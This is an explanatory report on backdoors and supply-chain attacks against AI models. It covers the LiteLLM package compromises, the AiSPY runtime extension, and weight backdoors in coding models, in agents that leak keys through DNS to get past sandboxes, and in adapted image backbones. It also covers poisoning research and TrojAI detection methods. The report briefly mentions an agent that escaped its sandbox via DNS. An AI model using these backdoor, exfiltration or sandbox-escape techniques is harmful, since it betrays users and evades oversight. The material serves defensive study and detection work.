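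Version pinning would have protected most people. Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install, so a new release is not installed until the developer changes that number. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, used pinned versions and was not affected by the attack.

Pinning a version number gives incomplete protection, because someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old release. PyPI's maintainers know of no such attack, but in July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison (2026) notes. A lock file gives more protection because it records each file's checksum, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Version labels on GitHub give less, since a project's owner can move them. The attackers moved nearly all the labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious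 code, so developers who had pinned it by label could still get the malware.

Developers who pin a version must still update it eventually, and anyone who did so on the morning of the attack would have installed the malware. PyPI therefore recommends waiting, such as for three days, before installing a new release. In March, the malware was quarantined well within that time. The delay also holds back security fixes, although some update tools exempt them. If everyone waited, fewer users would be able to notice a problem early, as McMahon did, but security companies scan new packages themselves. When attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, several companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026).

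Only LiteLLM's maintainers could have protected the publishing token. The stolen token stayed valid until somebody cancelled it, so the thieves could choose when to use it. PyPI offers an alternative called Trusted Publishers, which recognises a project's pipeline and gives it a short-lived token for each release. If LiteLLM had used this, the malicious Trivy would have had no stored PyPI token to copy. Isolated builds, in which the security scan and the release run in separate environments, would have solved the problem more directly, because a scanner doesn't need publishing credentials.

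LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after March and began separating the steps of its pipeline. On 21 October 2026 the pipeline nevertheless "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one office laptop could normally publish, but the team had widened the release rights that week so that two engineers could send out daily fixes. The attacker had the GitHub credentials of three engineers. One set was enough to switch off a protection and alter the pipeline, the second to approve the release, and the third to delete the logs. These details come from LiteLLM's early statements, parts of which it later found inaccurate or incomplete.

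Short-lived tokens are little help against someone who controls the pipeline that requests them. The signature was also genuine, but it showed only that the malware had come from LiteLLM's own pipeline. Pinning or a three-day delay would have worked again, because PyPI carried the October version for less than two hours. But the Docker image was no longer safe, because the attacker had also replaced the newest one.

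### How much AI had to do with it

In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, security chief at the software company AppOmni, describes the March attack as a software supply-chain compromise and "not just an abuse of model behavior". The malware did not use a model or tamper with one. Three days later, the same group attacked Telnyx, a package for telephone services, in much the same way. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* describes a similar, earlier attack on Ultralytics, an AI library that detects objects in images. The malicious versions of Ultralytics installed a cryptocurrency miner.

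AI did make LiteLLM a better target than most packages, because the library holds many keys and access to AI models is itself worth stealing. In October, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing, about four and a half hours after the theft, whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to AI models on Amazon's cloud. Someone with such access can run up large bills on the victim's account.

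The October attack also seems to have exploited a leak that an ordinary library probably wouldn't have. According to LiteLLM, the coding agent Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that passed through the gateway, and the gateway could save that text in its logs. LiteLLM initially concluded that the attacker had broken into the company's own gateway and found its engineers' tokens there. An agent handles whatever is on its user's screen or disk, so a log of its conversations can end up containing passwords that nobody meant to record.

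### AiSPY, a malicious addition to the runtime

An AI library can also be used to attack the model. The library that runs a model, called a runtime, handles every number that goes into or out of the model. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) present AiSPY, a malicious extension they built for ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime that can also train models. Runtimes accept extensions from outside companies because no single developer can support every AI accelerator. Extensions work directly on the numbers in memory to avoid slowing the model down. In their scenario, a developer installs AiSPY from a site such as PyPI, believing it will make the model run faster.

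Their main attacks take place during training. To create a backdoor with doctored examples, an attacker normally has to doctor perhaps 5 to 10% of the training data, which is difficult to arrange and fairly easy to detect. With AiSPY, one doctored image can be enough. The attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to the image, and AiSPY compares every training image with that pattern. When it finds a match, it removes the noise, feeds the image back into training repeatedly, and increases the image's effect on the weights. The model learns as if about a fifth of its training data were doctored, although anyone who inspects the data will find only one odd picture.

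Rahaman and colleagues first doctored 0.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without using AiSPY. The attack success rate was 0.9% when the trigger was a white square and 10.1% when it was a slight warping of the picture. With AiSPY, the rate rose above 97% for both triggers, even with only one doctored image. The researchers also report rates over 97% with one doctored image on two other collections, including the much larger ImageNet.

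AiSPY can also leak a language model's training recipe, the settings that may have taken a company weeks of computing time to find. It hides them in tiny changes to the weights, or trains the model to answer certain odd questions with code words. The researchers recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and data they tried. The extension opens no network connection of its own, and none of the five malware scanners the researchers used flagged it.

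These attacks leave traces in the finished model, so in principle someone could find them. In an appendix, Rahaman and colleagues describe a version that alters the output of a clean model while it runs. This is a greater worry for the owner of a device, because the answers would be wrong even though the model file matched its publisher's checksum.

All of this is laboratory work. An extension's access depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime gives it the widest access during training, while NVIDIA's TensorRT lets it see only the numbers for its own step. The paper cites the LiteLLM compromise, which it misdates to 2024, as evidence that attackers can get malicious code into AI libraries. The compromise does show that this is possible, but the malware's behavior exposed it within hours. A three-day delay works only if somebody finds the problem in that time, and AiSPY would be harder to notice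 because it causes no crash and contacts no unfamiliar server.

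## Models retrained to hide a harmful behaviour

The AiSPY extension has to be on the computer where a developer trains or runs a model. An attacker who publishes a model doesn't need such an extension, because they can train the harmful behaviour into the weights beforehand. The published file then contains only numbers, so switching from pickle to a safer format does not help. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) argue that such a model is safe to load but dangerous to run.

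Malicious code in a pickle file does its damage when the file is loaded, even if nobody queries the model. A harmful behaviour in the weights has no effect until the model receives an input that triggers it, and the damage then depends on how the model's output is used. A phone delivers a scam message if its filter labels the message as safe, and a coding agent may run a command that its model outputs. The poisoned chat templates of November 2026 had the same limit, but unlike weights, they were readable text.

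### How training creates a backdoor

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the desired ones. For a single example, the loss is often −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. The loss is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 3.00 when it is 5%.

An honest developer minimises the average loss over ordinary examples. Someone who wants a backdoor adds examples that contain the trigger, marks them with the attacker's preferred answer, and minimises a sum:

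*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>ordinary</sub>(θ) + λ × *L*<sub>triggered</sub>(θ)

Here θ is all the model's weights. Minimising *L*<sub>ordinary</sub>, the average loss on ordinary examples, keeps clean accuracy high. Minimising *L*<sub>triggered</sub>, the average loss on examples with the trigger, teaches the hidden behaviour. The attacker chooses λ to set how much the triggered examples count. An attacker who can change only the training data gets a similar effect by mixing in triggered examples, whose proportion takes the place of λ.

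The attacker wants the phone's scam filter from the earlier example to pass any scam that contains a certain phrase. The table compares three versions of the filter using invented numbers, with λ set to 1 and scams making up half of the ordinary messages.

| Version of the filter | Loss on ordinary messages | Loss on triggered scams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.05 (95% on the right label) | 3.22 (4% on "safe") | 3.27 |
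| Passes every message | 1.52 (95% on the right label for safe messages, 5% for scams) | 0.05 (95% on "safe") | 1.57 |
| Passes messages with the phrase, judges the rest normally | 0.06 (94% on the right label) | 0.07 (93% on "safe") | 0.13 |

The unchanged filter has a high loss because it still catches the scams containing the trigger phrase. A filter that passes every message lets those through but gets the ordinary scams wrong. The filter that reacts to the phrase and otherwise works normally has the lowest total loss. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower this total, so it tends to produce such a filter without the attacker having to work out which weights to change. The ordinary examples make the backdoor hard to notice because they raise the loss for any change in behaviour except the one tied to the phrase.

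Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the technique in *BadNets* (2017). *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes *BadNets* as the first work on backdoors in neural networks. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of American road signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. They then retrained the network for another task, as a customer might. The backdoor weakened but survived, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the sticker was in the picture.

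### Backdoors in coding models

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, but an attacker can fine-tune a finished one, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, tried this on an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first trained it to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when its instructions forbade this. She then trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

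It is less clear whether the harmful behaviour had a trigger. Digital Trends mentions none, but a French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes the technique as a way to implant behaviours that appear only under specific conditions. Without a trigger, the model would write vulnerable code for everyone, and an ordinary code review would have a fair chance of exposing it.

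Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test in which the security company AISLE fine-tuned five open-weight models, from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, to repair security flaws. In most projects, the models learned to make only the repair. The trigger for the hidden behaviour was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When repairing that code, the models learned to also insert a line that prints the word "Hacked". The line is harmless, but Mada warns that an attacker could train a model to insert a complex vulnerability.

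Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. Another 787 had the same kinds of flaw in other C programs and other operating systems, but without the line. These taught the models to react to Linux in particular and not to C code in general. Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples. Mada may have needed more because the trigger was narrower, though fewer might have worked.

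Mada then gave each model 941 repair tasks. All five inserted the line in each of the 613 Linux tasks, including 463 based on files that Mada had kept out of the training. None inserted it in the other 328, and the repairs were correct every time. Zero cases in 328 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, but a buyer who tried one of these models on a few of their own projects would almost certainly see only good repairs. Searching for a suspicious phrase would not help either, because the trigger is the general look of Linux code, including its file names and style. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30.

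### Backdoored models inside agents

An agent that runs commands by itself leaves no time for a reviewer to catch bad code before it runs. The security company ProjectDiscovery tested this risk in 2026 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Haryati and Zychlinski's summary, the company spent less than $50 fine-tuning a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and connected it to the agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made Codex download and run a script that read the files where projects often keep passwords and keys, then sent their contents to an outside server. ProjectDiscovery reported that the backdoor worked every time the phrase appeared and never on prompts without it.

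Many Western companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines so that their data does not go to a foreign server. Kaplan (2026) objects in *The Mole in the Model* that this treats the network as the threat, even though the agent that uses the model has the tools. A hostile model on a company's own machine can use those tools.

A stricter precaution is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no internet access. Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog built a backdoor to get past one. Sandboxes that block other traffic usually still allow DNS, the system that finds the address for a website's name, because most software barely works without it. A DNS lookup eventually reaches a server controlled by the name's owner, so the name itself can carry a short message. They fine-tuned another Qwen model to request, at the start of a conversation, one command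 that read a secret key and leaked it through DNS lookups. The model then answered the user's question as normal.

This model's trigger is the presence of a tool for running commands. Someone who tries the model in an ordinary chat program sees nothing unusual, and the attack does not depend on anything the user types. The researchers gave the model instructions that forbade the behaviour, and it still leaked the key in all 20 trials. Training took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max computer.

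The attack still needs an agent that runs the command without asking, a secret within its reach, and DNS lookups that get out to the public internet. In the experiment, a DNS server that answered only for approved names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups revealed the attempt. A company can therefore limit what a backdoored model does even if it can't find the backdoor. It has reason to do so even with a model it trusts. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research agent with no malicious training found a way out of its sandbox through DNS.

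### BadBone, a backdoor that waits for the customer

Developers often download a general image model, called a backbone, and adapt it to a specific task. One method that needs little computation is visual prompt learning. The developer keeps the model's weights unchanged and uses training to find a pattern of pixels, usually a frame around each picture, that makes the backbone sort pictures into the developer's categories. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor that works only after the developer has adapted the backbone in this way. The trigger, a small white square in the corner of a picture, has no effect on the backbone as downloaded.

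The attacker cannot know exactly which frame the customer will learn, so they imitate the customer. They learn a frame for the model, then keep the frame fixed while they train the backdoor into the weights, and repeat both steps. The loss for training the weights has three parts:

*L*(θ) = γ × *L*<sub>triggered</sub>(θ) + β × *L*<sub>customer</sub>(θ) + α × *L*<sub>original</sub>(θ)

*L*<sub>customer</sub> measures errors on clean pictures like the customer's, and *L*<sub>original</sub> measures errors on the backbone's original task. The weights γ, β and α set how much each part counts.

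Yang and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the formula, using a small image model called ResNet18 and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. With *L*<sub>triggered</sub> alone, the attack success rate was 100%, but accuracy fell to 10.5% on the customer's clean pictures, about the same as guessing, and to 3.1% on the original task. When only *L*<sub>original</sub> was left out, accuracy was 86.0% on the customer's task but 5.8% on the original one. When only *L*<sub>customer</sub> was left out, accuracy was 10.5% on the customer's task and 66.5% on the original one, so an attacker who drops either part ends up with a model that fails an obvious test.

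With all three parts, an adapted version of the larger ResNet50 put 98.7% of triggered pictures in the attacker's category, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. Before adaptation, the tampered and clean models both put 0.10% of triggered pictures there, so a tester who examined the download would miss the backdoor even if they had the right trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that two of the six published defences the researchers tried rated every tampered model as clean, and the other four did little better. NIST's warning about quantization concerns a similar difference between the model tested and the model used.

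The tampering lowered ResNet50's accuracy on its original task from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a customer could notice by comparing it with the published score. But few customers would complain, because accuracy on their own task rose from 51.6% to 91.0%. It rose because the attacker had already trained the model on similar pictures.

The attacker also has to guess the customer's task fairly well. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with a different collection of similar photographs, the attack success rate was still 97.6%. When they used pictures of faces, the rate was 79.3%, but the adapted model got only 11.5% of ordinary pictures right, too few for anyone to keep using it.

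### Poisoned documents in the training data

All of these attackers controlled the training. An outsider can instead try data poisoning, which means publishing doctored documents in the hope that a developer collects them as training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. That would make large models relatively safe, because a fixed percentage of a huge collection is a huge number of documents.

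*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. In this joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed, which Mada gives as around 250, hardly changed. If each document had 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about 0.004% of the smallest collection and 0.0001% of the largest. A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the behaviour.

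The main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic's caution that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as putting flaws into code. Further training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 2,000 examples almost removed it. Briefly suggests that such backdoors might therefore not survive the safety training that AI companies already do. But the corrective examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot write them.

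*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same pattern in a different kind of model, a classifier that screens conversations with a chatbot. It found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to put a backdoor into the classifier, whatever the size of its training set. However, the number that works for one kind of model may not work for another. In the AiSPY experiments, doctoring 0.5% of CIFAR-10, about 250 photographs, had little effect without the malicious extension.

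### Backdoors in a network's structure

Besides its weights, a model has an architecture, the arrangement of operations that turns input into an answer. An architectural backdoor is a small group of extra operations that check for the trigger and change the result when it is present. Retraining the weights can leave such a backdoor in place because it does not have to be learned. It is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights because a person or a program can go through the list of operations.

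The earliest architectural backdoors, from 2023, worked only on small image models and reacted to a checkerboard pattern. Küchler and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, put one into language models and used it to steal data. A server often processes several users' requests in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's request. The researchers added a few operations to the model so that a trigger in the attacker's request made it copy data from one place in the batch to another. The attacker could then receive another user's answer or replace it. In another version, the attacker could push the model into repeating another user's question. This worked in at least 88% of attempts on each of three models once the researchers had picked the best place for the change.

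Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that traces which users' data can affect each part of a model's output. They ran it on 1,680 model files from 519 Hugging Face repositories. It proved 361 files free of leaks between users, found leaks in 269, and was inconclusive on the rest. The leaks were unintentional and came from a form of quantization that rounds numbers while the model runs and sets the size of the rounding steps from the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch.

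Suppose one user's numbers all lie between −1 and 1. Rounding them to 256 levels gives steps of about 0.008. If another user's request adds a 10 to the batch, the steps grow to about 0.04, which slightly changes the first user's results. The change reveals a little about the other request, but Küchler and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit. The problem mainly concerns apps that send their requests to a shared server, because a phone that runs a model only for its owner has no one else's data in the batch.

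### The search for a real case

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker put a backdoor into the weights of a widely used model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reported in July no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in such models, and Help Net Security reports no record of BadBone in deployed systems. Mada writes that trojan models have already appeared in the wild, but the example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration model that spread false information. The poisoned GGUF models of November 2026 come closest to a criminal case, but their hidden instructions were in the chat templates rather than the weights.

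The lack of known cases is less reassuring because people don't have good ways of looking. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face covered templates and added data, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft announced a scanner for weights in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. Outside auditors usually can't access the training data either, as *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out, so they can't check it for doctored examples that would give an attacker away.

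An attacker could also hide a backdoored model among the many altered models already online. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered their weights to uncensor them. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Finding that such a model's weights differ from the original's doesn't show that it has a backdoor, because uncensoring it changes the weights too.

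Criminals may have had easier options than backdooring a model, though at $30 to $100 per model, cost is hardly the obstacle. The fake Privacy Filter could steal passwords as soon as someone ran its script, whereas a backdoored model is useful to an attacker only if the person who downloads it also uses it in the right setting, such as an agent with access to valuable keys. Waiting for that to happen matters less to an attacker who wants to get into one particular project, as in Mada's Linux example, and such a narrow backdoor would be among the hardest for anyone else to discover.

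## TrojAI, the US programme to detect hidden behaviour in models

Someone without access to a model's training data has to look for a backdoor in the finished weights. In February 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of finding backdoors like this. Work began in 2020 with the sole aim of detecting backdoors, which the programme calls Trojans. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), came out in January 2026. Researchers also tried the programme's detectors on models from public hubs and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system.

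### How NIST tested the detectors

NIST ran the tests. With its partners, it trained 19,264 models and gave about half of them backdoors, mostly by adding doctored examples to the training data. The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion weights. Each round of the competition covered one kind of task. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers, and later rounds covered text, object detection, malware detection and finally language models.

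In most rounds NIST split the models into three sets. It published one set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, and research teams used it to build detectors, which they sent to NIST as sealed software packages. NIST ran each detector on a hidden test set, on machines without network access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could not inspect the hidden models by hand, but they could submit about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the test set. NIST held back the third set to check for this. In the submissions it examined from one image round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but about equally well on the test set and the third set.

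The triggers became harder to find over time. In the early image rounds, the trigger was a coloured shape on a road sign. Later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some tinted the whole picture. In an object-detection example, a patch on one zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others in the herd. Some of the language models answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product.

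A detector estimates the probability that each model has a backdoor. NIST first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, a loss often used in training, calculated from the probability the detector gave to the right answer and averaged over all the models. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always gives 50% scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. An estimate of 99% for a clean model scores 4.61, while 60% scores 0.92, although a buyer who rejects any model above 50% would wrongly reject it in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such high scores.

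The programme therefore made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the chance that a detector assigns a higher probability of being backdoored to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. The measure depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so a detector can score 1 even if all its probabilities are close to 0.5.

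### Weight analysis

The quickest way to check a model is weight analysis, which looks for traces of tampering in the weights without running the model. A team starts with models that it knows to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, it calculates summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which describe the structure of the layer's table of weights. It trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups by these figures. It then calculates the same figures for the suspect model and uses the classifier to label it clean or backdoored.

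Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that a hidden trigger can leave a trace in a model's last layer. In a road-sign classifier, this layer has a row of weights for each kind of sign. If a trigger makes the classifier read every sign as a speed limit sign, the row for speed limits must respond to a much wider range of pictures than the other rows, including stop signs with the trigger on them. In many common networks, training achieves this by making the weights in that row more positive, so their sum is unusually high.

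Once a team has trained its classifier, checking a model takes little computation. One team's software checked all the models in a round of malware detectors in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. It did worse on object detection, where it took 34 hours and reached an AUC of only 0.75. Preparing the classifier takes more computation, because somebody has to train the known models it learns from, and these need to resemble the suspect model. Training them is manageable for small image classifiers but very expensive for large language models.

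Backdoors are harder to detect in large models because an attacker can build one from tiny changes to many weights, none of which looks unusual. The team found that its detection accuracy fell as models grew. The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary, so two models trained from scratch can do the same thing with their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of small image models. But sorting also discards information about where a change occurred, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for a group of larger models that started from the same pre-trained weights.

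Even when a TrojAI detector is right, it gives only the probability that a model contains hidden behaviour. It does not identify the trigger, so a buyer who suspects a supplier cannot demonstrate that behaviour to them.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion produces evidence of a backdoor by working backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For a road-sign classifier, an analyst picks a possible target, such as "speed limit", and puts a random patch on pictures of other signs. The analyst then calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of "speed limit", and makes many small changes until the patch fools the model on most of the pictures, while keeping the patch as small as possible. The search is repeated for the other targets. A large enough patch can fool any classifier, but in a backdoored one the attacker's target usually needs a much smaller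 patch than the others, because the model has already learned to react to a small trigger during training.

This takes far more computation than weight analysis. A classifier with 100 categories has 9,900 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to try. Researchers led by Purdue University concentrated on targets whose patch was shrinking fastest, which cut the time by 62 to 99% compared with two older scanners. Object detection is harder because the patch could also affect any of many places in the picture. Older scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. The Purdue group's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds and reached an AUC of 0.93 in the harder of two object-detection rounds.

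Trigger inversion, the search for a hidden trigger, works best when the trigger is small and always looks much the same. It works less well when the trigger is a tint over the whole picture, and several triggers with the same target can disrupt it. An attacker can also train the model so that small changes to a patch give the analyst less guidance in the search. Trigger inversion and weight analysis are both designed to find backdoors contained entirely in the model, so they miss HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between a model and a chip.

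Text is difficult in a different way, because an analyst cannot change a word slightly, as they can the brightness of a pixel. The Purdue group's PICCOLO avoids this problem by temporarily allowing mixtures, such as 70% of one word and 30% of another, and then picking the most likely real words.

A language model also has no short list of possible answers, so BAIT, from the same group, searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. It takes each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible start of that answer and adds it after a range of ordinary questions. The text that follows normally depends on the question, but in a backdoored model the right first token can bring out the same sentence after almost any question, because training has tied the words of that sentence together. BAIT works only when the attacker wants a fixed answer.

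### One image round and one language-model round

The table gives the trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues report for two rounds.

| Round | Models in the hidden test set | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | SRI International | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| | | Purdue | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| | | Indiana University | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | SRI International | 1.00 | 0.28 |
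| | | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Indiana's detector ranked the image models slightly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was about twice that of always answering 50%, so it must have been confidently wrong fairly often. The two detectors in the language-model round ranked every model correctly but gave cautious probabilities. A cross-entropy of 0.28 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 76% each time.

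The perfect scores are weaker evidence than the 0.93 for images, because they come from only 12 models. If six of those were clean, a detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still have about a one in eleven chance of getting all six right. The triggers were also easy to expose, because NIST had trained the models on them so heavily that a model given the first word of its trigger phrase would often complete the phrase.

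Detectors that scored well in one round did not always do well in others. SRI's detectors for the February 2021 round did poorly on models from two earlier image rounds, and each team had to do a lot of new work to move from images to text.

### Natural Trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a small patch that reliably fools a model even though nobody planted it. The model has learned a shortcut from its training data. If nearly all its pictures of cows show grass, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Similarly, a phone's scam filter that has seen a certain bank's name only in genuine messages might let through any scam that mentions the bank. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a natural Trojan. A criminal who discovers it can use it like a planted trigger.

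The Purdue group built a tool, Ex-Ray, to distinguish patches that trigger a planted backdoor from those that exploit a natural difference between two categories. It first finds which internal features distinguish ordinary pictures of the two categories, then which features the patch changes. If these largely match, the patch is probably natural. The developers compare this to two men who differ only in their noses. A patch that makes the model mistake one man for the other by giving him the other's nose exploits a real difference between them. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three scanners by 2 to 41%.

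NIST tried to keep natural Trojans out of its tests by making its models as accurate and as hard to fool as it reasonably could. Natural Trojans still caused many false alarms. Models on public hubs may have been built without such care, so false alarms could be more common there than in the competition.

Ex-Ray cannot always tell whether a trigger was planted, because an attacker can choose an everyday feature, such as glasses or a red car. Even a perfect reconstruction of that trigger would look like a shortcut the model had learned by itself. A scan can show that a model has an exploitable weakness, but often cannot show whether anyone intended it. That uncertainty matters little to someone deciding whether to install the model, but is a serious problem for anyone who wants to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

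### Screening when backdoors are rare

About half of the models in TrojAI had backdoors. In a test with 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 90 backdoored and 5 clean models, so about 95% of its warnings would be correct. On a model hub, the proportion of backdoored models is unknown but surely far smaller, so a smaller share of the detector's warnings would be correct.

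Now suppose that 1 model in 10,000 on a hub has a backdoor. Among a million models, 100 are backdoored and 999,900 are clean. The detector flags 90 of the backdoored models and 49,995 of the clean ones:

90 ÷ (90 + 49,995) ≈ 1 ÷ 560

Only about 1 in 560 flagged models has a backdoor, even though the detector is as good as before. The hub would have to investigate about 50,000 models, or remove them and anger tens of thousands of honest developers.

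If a second, equally good detector checked the flagged models and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, 81 backdoored models and about 2,500 clean ones would remain flagged, so about 1 in 32 would be backdoored. But a natural Trojan that fools one detector may well fool the other, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

For half of its warnings to be right after a single check, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.009% of clean models. To show this with 95% confidence, its developers would have to test it on about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI made fewer than 10,000 clean models in total, across many tasks.

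A company choosing one model for its product is in a better position. With the same detector, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 95,000. A warning raises the original chance to 1 in 560. That is still low, but the company may lose little by picking another model.

### Language models after TrojAI

Despite the perfect scores of 2024, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis that makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They argue that the number of possible inputs is enormous and that newer triggers are subtle, since a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this assessment is too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase but fair for those with subtler triggers.

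The Purdue group tested BAIT on more than 100 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner, which gets the model to output its own trigger instead of searching every possible text. Backdoored models tend to memorise the doctored examples from their training. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and collects the text it generates under 510 different settings for choosing each word. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and treats each as a candidate trigger.

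The next step is to put each candidate *x* in front of ordinary questions and calculate a score:

*L*(*x*) = γ × *A*(*x*) + δ × *H*(*x*) + ζ × *D*(*x*)

*A* measures how strongly the model's attention links the words of the question to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's words connect mostly with one another, so *A* is low. *H* is mainly the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain each next word is, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. *D* measures how probable the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A real trigger should have a low total. Random text might also have a low *A*, but it would usually change the answer little, so *D* would stay high.

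Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on ordinary questions and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour. It does not need the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors in language models.

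The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected 83% of their backdoored Llama models and 100% of the Phi ones, while BAIT, another scanner, detected 77% and 92%. The team tested about a dozen models of each kind, so each gap amounts to roughly one model.

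The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a range that includes many models that fit on a phone or laptop. However, testing 13 clean models is too few to show how the scanner would perform on a hub, because a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. The last step also needs a separate test for each kind of harm. For insecure code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws. Checking for leaked passwords would require a different test. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of protection.

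Triggers based on meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028, are harder to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a simpler version of the problem, in which they already knew the harmful behaviour and only had to find the trigger. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

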